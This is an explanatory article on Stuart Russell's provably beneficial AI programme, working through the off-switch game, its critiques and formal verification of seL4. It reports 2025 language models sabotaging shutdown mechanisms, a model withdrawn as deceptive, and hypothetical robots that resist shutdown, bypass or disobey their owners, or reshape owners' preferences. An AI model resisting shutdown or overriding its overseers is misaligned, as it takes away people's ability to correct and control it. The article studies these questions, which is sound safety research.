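# Can AI systems be engineered to be provably beneficial, and can assistants and home robots teach them what people value?

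## Russell's two claims and the ideas they rest on

Provably beneficial artificial intelligence is a research programme that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has promoted since the mid-2010s. It aims to build machines for which a theorem shows, under stated assumptions, that people can expect to be better off with the machine than without it. The programme is partly a criticism of the field of AI, whose standard textbook Russell co-wrote. He thinks AI researchers have become very good at building machines that achieve objectives but have given little thought to where the objectives should come from.

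In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell made two claims. The first is that AI should become a field that builds systems proved to be good for people, whereas at present it builds systems that optimise whatever objective someone gives them. The second is that this might work in practice, because people have left enormous written and filmed records of what they do and how others react, and because companies selling robots and assistants would soon have strong commercial reasons to get human values right. The two claims are separate, since the mathematics might hold while the market rewards something else, or companies might teach their machines what people want quite well without proving anything.

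### Fixed objectives and King Midas

Nearly all AI systems follow what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. For example, a navigation program takes a destination and a cost function for roads, and returns the route with the lowest total. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) pointed out that neighbouring fields work the same way. Control theorists minimise a cost function and statisticians minimise a loss function, both of which are specified from outside.

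An objective is usually written as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In Russell's example of backgammon, the reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, depending on who won, by how much, and how far the players had raised the stakes. Because nobody can predict the dice, a program picks the move with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. A move that gains 2 points with probability 0.6 and loses 2 with probability 0.4 has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4.

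The rules of backgammon supply its reward function, but outside games there are no such rules to rely on. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and lost his food, his drink and his family. Russell (2014) describes the problem mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a machine controls n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, the machine will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Nothing in the objective penalizes those values, and they may bring a small gain elsewhere. For example, if a car's only objective is to reach the airport quickly, the variables left out include passenger comfort and pedestrian safety.

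Greater capability makes this worse, because a stronger optimiser finds extremes that a weaker one misses. In slides for a talk, Russell gave social media as an example that had already happened. The companies' objective was to maximise clicks, which sounds like a way of learning what people want, but the software could also raise clicks by making people more predictable.

### Machines that do not know the objective

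Russell's remedy starts from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which behaviour earns more of them, whereas in the inverse version it observes behaviour and works out what reward function would explain it. For example, a domestic robot that sees its owner take the trouble to grind beans and make coffee every morning raises its estimate of how much the owner values coffee.

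Russell saw two flaws in using this technique alone. First, the robot could end up wanting coffee for itself, when it should want the owner to have some. Second, watching is a slow way to learn. The robot would learn faster if the owner showed it where the spare coffee is and if it could ask what the steam button does. So Russell and his colleagues put the person and the machine into a single model, the assistance game (first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. People know what they value in much the same way that they know the difference between "cat" and "cut", which they can hear without being able to write down the acoustic rule.

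Russell's three principles stand behind the model:

1. The machine's purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible. It has no purpose of its own and no built-in wish to survive.
2. The machine is uncertain at first what those values are, and may never become certain.
3. The machine can learn about human values by observing the choices people make.

The second principle is the unusual one. A machine is uncertain in this sense when its program holds a range of possible reward functions with a probability for each. By itself, this uncertainty doesn't change what the machine does, which may be why researchers neglected it. Suppose a robot's program assigns a 60% probability to its owner wanting coffee and 40% to tea, and the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Coffee has an expected value of 6 and tea 4, so the robot makes coffee, just as it would with fixed rewards of 6 for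 coffee and 4 for tea.

If the robot first waits to see which tin the owner reaches for, it makes the right drink every time and earns 10, minus any penalty for waiting. A robot with fixed rewards of 6 and 4 gains nothing by watching, because the owner's choice cannot change those rewards. Asking, waiting and accepting correction become worthwhile only when the machine treats its objective as unknown and people's actions as evidence about it. Much of the programme depends on this, including a theorem about when a robot gains by leaving its off-switch enabled.

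The same idea changes the role of a reward button. In the standard account, pressing "good" gives the machine a reward, so a clever enough machine would do best to seize the button or manipulate the person. Under Russell's account, the press is only evidence about what the person prefers, so a machine that tampered with the button would gain nothing and ruin its source of information.

### Cats, assistants and awkward owners

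Russell's essay makes the commercial argument in only a few sentences. If one badly designed domestic robot cooks the cat for dinner because it fails to account for the cat's sentimental value exceeding its nutritional value, he writes, "the domestic robot industry will be out of business". He also expected personal digital assistants to become a significant market before the end of the 2010s, and saw obvious benefits in an assistant that adapts quickly to its owner's complex preferences. He had told the cat story before, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). In that version, the fridge is empty and the children are hungry, and Russell adds that a "values industry" will have to develop to prevent such incidents.

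The cat argument has two weaknesses. First, if one company's robot can ruin the whole industry, careful companies lose business because of a careless one, and each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. Russell wrote in 2022 that failures would damage entire industries, but he concluded that economic incentives would favour rigorous standards early on. That is plausible, but it is a different mechanism from companies competing to understand their customers. Second, a cat in the oven is an unusually obvious failure, and owners cannot punish mistakes they never notice. Russell's own social media example suggests that a company can profit greatly from software that learns a lot about people and serves them badly. Whether makers lose business when their products fail has to be checked against the commercial record.

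The other practical argument relies on the vast records of human behaviour, which provide plenty of evidence, but what that evidence means is often unclear. Russell conceded that people are irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and limited in how much they can compute. When two people play chess, one of them usually loses, though not on purpose. The losing move is equally consistent with a player who wanted to win but miscalculated and one who wanted to lose and calculated perfectly. More games of the same kind may not show which explanation is right. The machine needs a model of how people actually think, and Russell accepted that this would take much better models than researchers had.

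People also differ, and their wants can conflict, so a robot in a shared house has to trade one person's wishes against another's. Some people are evil, and Russell's tentative answer to this borrows from Kant. He suggests that a reward function that puts little or negative value on the well-being of others fails a kind of consistency test, because if everyone had it, nobody would obtain much reward. This test screens out a person who cares about nobody, but someone who is kind to most people and hates a few might well pass.

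By 2022 Russell had added the difficulty that preferences change with experience. A machine could therefore meet its objective by gradually changing its owner into someone easier to satisfy. It is also unclear whether the machine should serve the preferences its owner has now or the ones they will have years later.

### Proof, testing and what makes a field engineering

A test shows what a system does in the cases tried, while a proof shows that a statement holds in every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought of trying. Suppose a home robot moves at no more than 1 metre per second, takes at most 0.1 seconds to react, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared or harder. It travels at most 0.1 metres before it starts braking, and then at most v²/2b = 0.25 metres, where v is the speed and b the braking rate. So it always stops within 0.35 metres, which no number of test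 runs could establish.

If somebody then mops the kitchen, the robot's braking drops to 0.5 metres per second squared on the wet floor, and it needs 1.1 metres to stop. The proof contains no error, but it assumed a drier floor. Russell described the standard defence against this problem to Quanta Magazine, using air traffic control as an example. Engineers write a very conservative description of the physical world, with generous limits on how aircraft may accelerate, and their theorems hold for real aircraft as long as the aircraft stay within those limits.

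Proofs of benefit are also limited because they concern expected value. Russell described the result for assistance games as showing that, in some cases, the person's expected reward is higher when the robot is available, whatever the person's reward function. He later wrote, more carefully, that the robot's value to people is not negative, given certain assumptions about its initial probabilities, such as that it doesn't start by giving zero probability to what its owner really wants.

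Even if the assumptions hold, a machine could meet Russell's definition of beneficial and still fail his commercial test, because a positive average can include severe harm to a few households. Suppose a robot does 1 unit of good in 99 of every 100 households and 50 units of harm in the other. Its expected value is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, which is above zero. But if Russell is right about the cat, the harm in that one household would be enough to end the industry.

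Russell wants AI to be an engineering discipline like bridge building. Unlike a craftsman, who learns by trial and long experience, a bridge engineer writes down what load and wind the bridge must withstand, then calculates from the strength of the steel whether the design will hold before anyone builds it. Engineers also add a margin for whatever the calculation has missed. Under the usual airworthiness rules, for example, an airliner's structure must bear one and a half times the greatest load its makers expect in service. When something fails anyway, the profession changes its practice. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in a moderate wind in 1940, wind-tunnel tests became a normal part of designing long suspension bridges.

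By that standard, Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, found AI closer to avant-garde cookery than to aviation or nuclear power. He imagined an aviation industry that had given up on aeroplanes and bred larger and larger birds instead. The regulator objects that in every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and asks for proof that the birds are safe. The breeders cannot provide it because they did not design the birds from parts they understood. Russell prefers systems that are safe by construction, and he even said that if developers did the job right, they would not have to test at all.

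In practice, aircraft engineers test a great deal, partly to find out whether their calculations match the aircraft they have built. Russell also granted that "safe" is too vague a property to prove, since it depends on context and culture. He suggested starting by proving that a system will obey narrower prohibitions, such as not copying itself without permission.

When somebody calls a machine provably beneficial, one should ask most of the same questions as about a bridge: what exactly the maker guarantees, what model of the machine and its surroundings the guarantee relies on, and what happens on failure. If the machine acts on people's behalf, one must also ask who supplied the values. Bridge engineers seldom have to ask this, because everyone agrees that the deck should stay up.

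For the braking robot, the guarantee is a stopping distance, and the model is a top speed, a reaction time and a minimum braking rate. An engineer supplied the values by deciding that collisions were what mattered, and the owner taught the robot nothing. On a wet floor the robot could brake more slowly than the model assumes and bruise someone's shin, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The proof is valid, but because it covers only collisions, it would also hold for a robot that stopped short of the cat and then cooked it.

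### From "provably aligned" to "unattainable"

Russell's wording has changed over the years. On 14 November 2014, in a reply on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate, he called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". When Quanta Magazine asked about the phrase a few months later, he said it was deliberately provocative, because it joined two things that seem incompatible. He expected that the machine would not understand some "bits and pieces" of human values, but he hoped to prove that a machine with the basics right could not be very harmful.

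By January 2017 the slogan had changed, and in his slides Russell (2017) urged the field towards "provably beneficial systems". Alignment means that a machine pursues what people want, whereas benefit is a result for people, which a machine can deliver even if it understands them only partly. Russell presented the idea to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a podcast page on the physicist Sean Carroll's site Preposterous Universe, summarises the book's proposal as programming computers to work out our goals from our behaviour instead of trying to build those goals in. In the *New York Times* that October, Russell (2019) defined beneficial machines as those whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives, rather than the machine's own objectives as in the standard model.

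In early October 2026, The Information published an interview with Russell under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regretted it. People take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, a goal he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can finish alignment once and then leave the system to run.

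Russell gave up only a reading of the word that his second principle had ruled out from the start, so this is not the retraction it sounds like. A machine that knew exactly what people want would be the standard model with a flawless objective written in. Under the principle, the machine may never have such an objective, and the programme does not need it to. In the example of the two tins, the robot is useful because it is uncertain about its guess and keeps watching. A robot that mistook its guess for perfect knowledge would stop watching and go on making coffee for a tea drinker. Russell had made the same point in 2015 about the leftover bits and pieces.

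His demand for evidence before release has, if anything, become stricter. In September 2026, he objected to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to pace the development of the most advanced systems. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) summarises his remarks, which he made to the *Guardian*. Russell argued that slowing down to allow time for safety research was the wrong idea. He said that a new aircraft enters service only when it has passed all its trials and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He also compared AI with aviation in 2024, but did not mention trials then.

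## The off-switch game: a proof that a robot helps its owner

Once a machine has been certified and put into service, the obvious safeguard is being able to turn it off, which Alan Turing mentioned in a 1951 radio talk. But a capable machine may have a reason to prevent this, even if nobody designed it to want to survive. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so while switched off, so staying on helps it achieve that goal.

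In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove a robot's reason to disable its off-switch by adjusting its rewards. At best they got a robot that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues instead looked for conditions under which a robot calculates that it will get a better result if the switch keeps working.

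### The game and the theorem

The game has one owner, one robot and one decision. Suppose a home robot could throw out the papers on the kitchen table, and let U be what this is worth to the owner. If the papers are all junk, U is +10. If her passport form is among them, U is −20. The owner knows which it is, while the robot's program assigns a probability of 0.8 to junk and 0.2 to the form. The robot moves first and has three options:

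- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The owner then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Both players receive the same reward, so the robot does best by choosing whatever is best for the owner on average. If the robot acts at once, the expected value E[U] is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

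The robot does better by waiting if its owner judges correctly. She lets it go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). In the example, this is 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, for an average of 8.

The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

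Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

In the example, Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. Δ is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot's program assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is strictly positive. Waiting then beats acting by the average loss the owner prevents, and it beats switching off by the average gain the robot would otherwise miss.

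This is a version of a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the information is the owner's choice about the switch, which helps only because it depends on U. Suppose instead that a power cut, unrelated to the papers, would stop a waiting robot a quarter of the time. Waiting would then be worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot with a fixed reward of 4 for clearing the table has the same reason not to wait for its owner, because any chance that she will press the switch makes waiting worth less than acting.

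The owner does better with the uncertain robot than without it, since she expects 8 instead of 0. The robot's best option can never have an expected value below 0, because it can always switch itself off. So if its probabilities are right, the robot can be beneficial in Russell's sense without deferring to anyone, even if its owner has terrible judgement. It will defer only if the owner is good enough at judging what it proposes.

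### Owners who make mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not the papers are junk. Waiting then yields 8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e. This is more than the 4 from acting at once as long as e is below 1/3, so the robot should still ask an owner who is right three times out of four.

Now suppose the robot has looked at the papers more closely, and its program gives junk a probability of 0.98. Acting yields 9.4 and waiting yields 9.8 − 10.2e, so the robot should wait only if e is below about 0.04. If the owner is wrong one time in ten, it will throw the papers out without asking. The same calculation gives the following results for other probabilities:

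| Probability that the papers are junk | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Δ | Robot defers only if the owner errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% of the time |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 0.998 | 9.94 | 9.98 | 0.04 | 0.4% |

The robot defers less as it becomes more confident, and if its owner makes ordinary human mistakes, it stops deferring well before it is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch.

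A constant error rate is crude, since people are more careful when a lot is at stake. In the 2016 model, the owner allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic owner. With β = 5, she blocks the useful tidying 12% of the time but lets the robot throw out the form only 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7 in the original example, so the robot still defers. If the robot is 98% sure that the action is useful, it doesn't defer, because waiting is worth about 8.6 and acting 9.4.

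If the robot's beliefs about U also follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive has an exact formula:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the probability of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. So σ² × E[π′(U)] is large when the robot is very uncertain and the owner's choices closely follow the action's real value. The subtracted term, |μ| × Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if the owner overruled it at random.

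*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed the need to assume a bell curve or any particular pattern of mistakes. It showed that what the robot should do depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, how often the owner judges correctly when the action is good, and how often when it isn't.

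Their result can distinguish nervous owners from careless ones. If the owner of the untidy table blocks good actions with probability d and allows bad ones with probability f, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − d) − 4f. If she approves everything (d = 0, f = 1), waiting is worth 4, the same as acting without asking. If she catches every mistake but also blocks 60% of the useful tidying, waiting is worth only 3.2, so the robot does better to act without asking. This serves her well on average, but many people would be alarmed to own a robot that ignores them because they are too careful.

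The game also assumes that asking doesn't inconvenience the owner. If each interruption lowers the owner's payoff by 0.5, the robot should still ask in the original example, where Δ is 4, but not once its confidence reaches 0.98 and Δ is 0.4. This matters for products because few people would keep a robot that asked about every sheet of paper.

A company could make its robots defer more by programming them to be less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who does this, with market research as the evidence about what customers want. The robots became easier to correct but less useful, especially when they had more actions to choose from. Customers got the most value when the robots' uncertainty matched the evidence.

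### Obedience and mistaken robots

Owners may be right to want a robot's deference to fade. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and can either follow each one or do something it calculates the person would like better. They proved that a robot that makes the best use of its evidence does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person's orders are always perfect.

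In their simulations, the robot chose among ten actions and gradually learned a person's preferences from their orders. It obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best. More erratic people gave it poorer evidence, so it learned more slowly, but they gained more from its independence in the end.

All this depends on the robot having the right model of the person, and Milli and colleagues thought it almost certain that real models would be wrong. When a model left out features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have. For example, a robot with no representation of sentimental value would have to treat an order to keep a broken mug as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient. They advised designers to give robots richer models than seem necessary, and to err on the side of obedience for now.

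*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate between Milli and colleagues and Ryan Carey about whether this behaviour is a feature or a bug. Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where the robot's model is wrong. Suppose the robot's program assigns a probability of 0.98 to the papers being junk, but the true figure is 0.5. The owner errs one time in ten, so the robot doesn't ask. It expects to produce 9.4 but on average produces 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, which leaves her worse off than if she had no robot. If it had asked, she would have gained 3.5 on average.

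Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrated this with a programming error. In his game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, which turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human orders.

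The robot is faulty and the action is harmful 5% of the time. The resulting disaster contributes −50 × 0.05 = −2.5 to the average, and the other cases contribute at most 1.45, so people are better off without such robots. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty calculation gives it no reason to. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys. This yields 1 from each of the nine working robots and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9.

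Hard-coding is not enough if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works, and Carey's faulty robot does so when it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down also fails, because robots that work correctly then shut themselves down and produce nothing. If the designers make that reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing, the result depends on whether avoiding the button happens to raise or lower its reward slightly. Carey therefore argued for a small separate module that monitors for shutdown commands and has code that engineers could prove correct. He thought it was feasible to build a robot with no incentive to disable the module, but he did not design one.

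Milli and colleagues had proposed a check for bad models. The robot obeys for a while, compares the orders with what its model predicted, and keeps obeying permanently if the predictions were poor. Carey answered with an example of a robot that cannot tell two actions apart and records both under one name. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the check. It then always performs the worse of the two actions, and if the better one was shutting down, nobody can stop it.

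The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, so Carey doesn't refute it. But he seems right that the theorem cannot replace a working button. People would mostly want to press the button after the designers have made a serious mistake, so a button that works only when they haven't is of little use.

### Robots that have finished learning

A robot has a reason to defer to its owner only while the owner knows something it doesn't, even if the robot's beliefs are correct. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the best-known version of this objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Soares works. The robot could learn what people want by watching them, and once it had learned everything available, it would no longer need their corrections. If it could foresee this, it might also resist shutdown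 now so that it would still be running when it finished learning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out the gap themselves. In their game, the robot can learn only from the owner's decision about the switch. Suppose it could instead disable the switch, read the papers carefully, and then decide. If reading reduces the payoff by c, this would yield 8 − c, compared with 8 − 12e for waiting. With an owner who errs one time in ten (e = 0.1), the robot does better to disable the switch whenever c is less than 1.2.

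One reply is that this does the owner no harm, because a robot that has learned which papers are junk will throw out only the junk, and she would have no reason to stop it. The reply works if the right answer was among the possibilities the robot started with.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that is unsure only about people's favourite colour, and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in that colour. People who tried to stop it could at most shift its probabilities from one colour to another, because every goal it considers possible involves paperclips. Once it had settled on a colour, it would be as hard to stop as a machine built with a fixed objective.

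Designing the robot to stay uncertain forever would undermine the theorem. A press of the switch can influence the robot only if people's behaviour is evidence about what they want, and in that case the robot can also learn from everything else they do. If no observation could reduce its uncertainty, the robot would treat the average of the possible objectives as a fixed objective.

So the dispute depends on whether anyone can write down an initial range of goals that includes the right one. Without such a range, the robot stops deferring while people still need to correct it, rather than once deference is no longer needed. The game cannot settle this, because it is set up so that the owner's true value comes from the same distribution that the robot starts with.

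### Robots that know things their owners don't

The owner in the original game knows everything relevant about the action, but a real assistant may have read files that its user hasn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, let the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They found that an AI may do best to bypass even a human who never makes a reasoning error.

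In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, which was written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
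|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the average is −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. Always asking therefore yields an average of 1 overall.

The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code then contributes (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The user can infer from the question that the assistant has the newer code, so she agrees only if her computer runs version 2.0. The newer code therefore contributes 5/4, for a total of 7/4.

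If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss, as in the 2016 game. The AI never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Garber and colleagues found a case where the AI defers less when the human knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the user sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the whole number, the assistant does best to run one kind of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, even though she decides less often.

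Letting the assistant send short messages can have the same effect. But if it can report everything it has seen, the human can safely make every decision. In the file example this would yield (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than any arrangement where the assistant doesn't share what it knows. This favours building assistants that explain what they have found before asking for approval, although people may not have time to read a full explanation.

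In these results, the assistant that bypasses its user benefits her more on average, by the stated measure, than one that defers to her, even when nobody makes a mistake. Garber and colleagues warn that such a measure may leave out some of what people care about. That could well include having the final say.

### Adding rules to uncertainty

In the 2016 game, the robot starts with some beliefs about U already in place. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot forms these beliefs. The human compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates from her choices how much she would like a new recipe. It can then cook the new recipe, keep to the old one or let her decide.

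The results agree with the original theorem. A robot that is uncertain about the human's tastes should always defer to her if her choices are perfect. If she sometimes errs, a robot with no uncertainty should never defer, and an uncertain one should defer only when doing so has a higher expected payoff. If communication reduces the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human whose choices are perfect.

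Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect comparisons. They tried four estimation methods. Three tracked the robot's uncertainty, and robots using them deferred some of the time. The fourth kept only the most probable estimate, and the robot using it never deferred. The researchers treat this method as equivalent to an ordinary neural network and conclude that designers should avoid models that don't measure their uncertainty.

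The simulation's result was almost inevitable, because a robot that keeps only one estimate can never calculate that asking would improve the outcome. The simulation does not test the neural networks in real assistants, which may represent uncertainty in ways their designers did not plan.

People also cannot always rank their options. In a second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) considered what happens when someone has to choose anyway. A person who finds two options incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. To the robot this looks like erratic judgement, which gives it less reason to defer. Companies that train chatbots on human comparisons usually force such choices, so the researchers recommend letting people answer that they cannot compare the options.

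The second paper also deals directly with shutdown and builds on *The shutdown problem* by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024). Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Benavoli and colleagues respond by giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying an order to shut down.

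*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a related guarantee for an adapted version of Garber's game. ("Corrigible" means willing to accept correction and shutdown.) This guarantee also relies on a small set of specially designed utilities, along with formal definitions of truthfulness, reversible actions and a working off-switch.

This goes some way towards Carey's position, because the robot's obedience now comes from something its designers deliberately built in. But if the robot is never quite certain that a shutdown order would get through, absolute priority means that even a tiny improvement in that chance outranks the whole task, and the robot could spend all day checking its switch. Designers would have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

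### What the theorem leaves open about neural networks

In the off-switch game, "provably beneficial" means that the owner's expected value is not negative. This holds if the robot's reward is the owner's utility U, its probabilities are right, and it picks the option with the highest expected value. Guaranteeing that the robot also leaves its switch alone requires the further assumptions that the owner judges U correctly, that asking loses no value, and that the robot can't get the same information another way. The game covers only a single decision.

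A mathematician can assume these things, but a company has to find out whether they are true of the neural network it has trained. Nobody writes a list of possible goals and their probabilities into a language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and many different internal procedures could produce the same outputs. Some might resemble the uncertain robot's calculation, while others might pursue a fixed goal or consist of habits that happened to earn good scores.

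*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that trained systems usually end up with settled goals, in which case the theorem would give them no reason to defer. It also describes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference stable. If Christiano is right, a network might reliably accept correction because of its training rather than because of the theorem.

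The evidence so far shows at least that AI systems do not automatically defer to people. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take priority.

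These experiments don't show what the models were computing, and good behaviour would be just as hard to interpret. An assistant that asks before deleting a file may have worked out that its user knows something it doesn't, or it may ask because the people who rated its answers during training liked being asked.

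## A helicopter running on proved software, and the falling cost of proof

Carey's plan for a shutdown button needed a small module whose code engineers could prove correct. Such proofs are the part of the off-switch debate closest to existing practice. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a written requirement, called the specification, in every case the model covers. Its best-known product is seL4, an operating-system kernel from the Australian research organisation NICTA (later Data61). Boeing engineers put seL4 into a helicopter for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which also hired professionals to attack the aircraft.

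A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the memory and the processor, so an error in it can expose every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only what needs full privileges, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. This keeps it to about 10,000 lines of C code.

### How a proof about a program works

The home robot of the braking example must never exceed 1 metre per second. Suppose its motors receive their speed, in millimetres per second, from this function:

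```
int limit(int v) {
    if (v > 1000) return 1000;
    return v;
}
```

The specification is one line: for every integer v, limit(v) ≤ 1000.

An engineer also needs a model of the program to prove anything about the function. The model is a mathematical description of what each line does when it runs, and it has to match the processor's behavior in detail. On most processors, a 16-bit integer jumps from 32,767 to −32,768 when a program adds one to it, and a model with unlimited integers would miss this.

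The proof then covers everything the model allows. If v is above 1000, the function returns 1000, which meets the specification. Otherwise v is at most 1000 and the function returns it unchanged. These two cases cover all 4,294,967,296 values of a 32-bit integer, without anyone having to run the program.

Finally, a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. People who rely on the result have to trust the checker but not the proof's author, because the checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it.

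The seL4 proof has the same parts on a much larger scale. Its main theorem is that every behaviour of the C code is one that the specification allows. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, illustrate this with the scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next. In simplified form, the specification takes a few lines: pick any task that is ready to run, or else idle. The C code takes hundreds of lines because it has to choose quickly, and it is correct as long as its choice is always among the permitted ones. (A scheduler that idled forever would also meet this simplified specification.)

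The team then proved security properties, including that no program can alter data unless the system's access policy permits it. They also extended the proofs to the machine code for one type of processor, so users of that processor don't have to trust the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions.

All this took a lot of work. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put the correctness proof at about 480,000 lines, or 48 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the team's tools took another nine. Klein and colleagues put the total proof effort, including the later security proofs, at 18 person-years for 8,700 lines of C.

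A comparable kernel without proofs took six person-years. Klein and colleagues conclude that verified software takes 3.3 times as much work as ordinary software, based on 20 person-years (2 + 18) against those six. Including the nine person-years spent on tools would raise the ratio to 4.8. They also estimate that certifying the kernel at the highest conventional level would have taken more than 45.9 person-years and provided weaker evidence.

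This may be worth the effort for a kernel that many products can share. But 8,700 lines in 20 person-years is about two lines per person per working day, and at that rate a program of 100,000 lines would take 230 person-years. Fisher and colleagues also cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

### Attacking the quadcopter and the helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether proofs could protect real vehicles. Its aircraft team worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry two pilots. According to Computerworld, the team's project budget was US$18 million over four and a half years.

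The attackers, known as the red team, came from the research firm Draper and the security-testing company AIS (Aviation Today, 2016). They had six weeks for each round and were given all the source code and design documents. DARPA ruled out attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access.

Before the researchers made any changes, the red team broke into both the quadcopter and the helicopter. While the quadcopter was in the air, they instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. In 2013 they got far enough into the helicopter's systems that they could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere.

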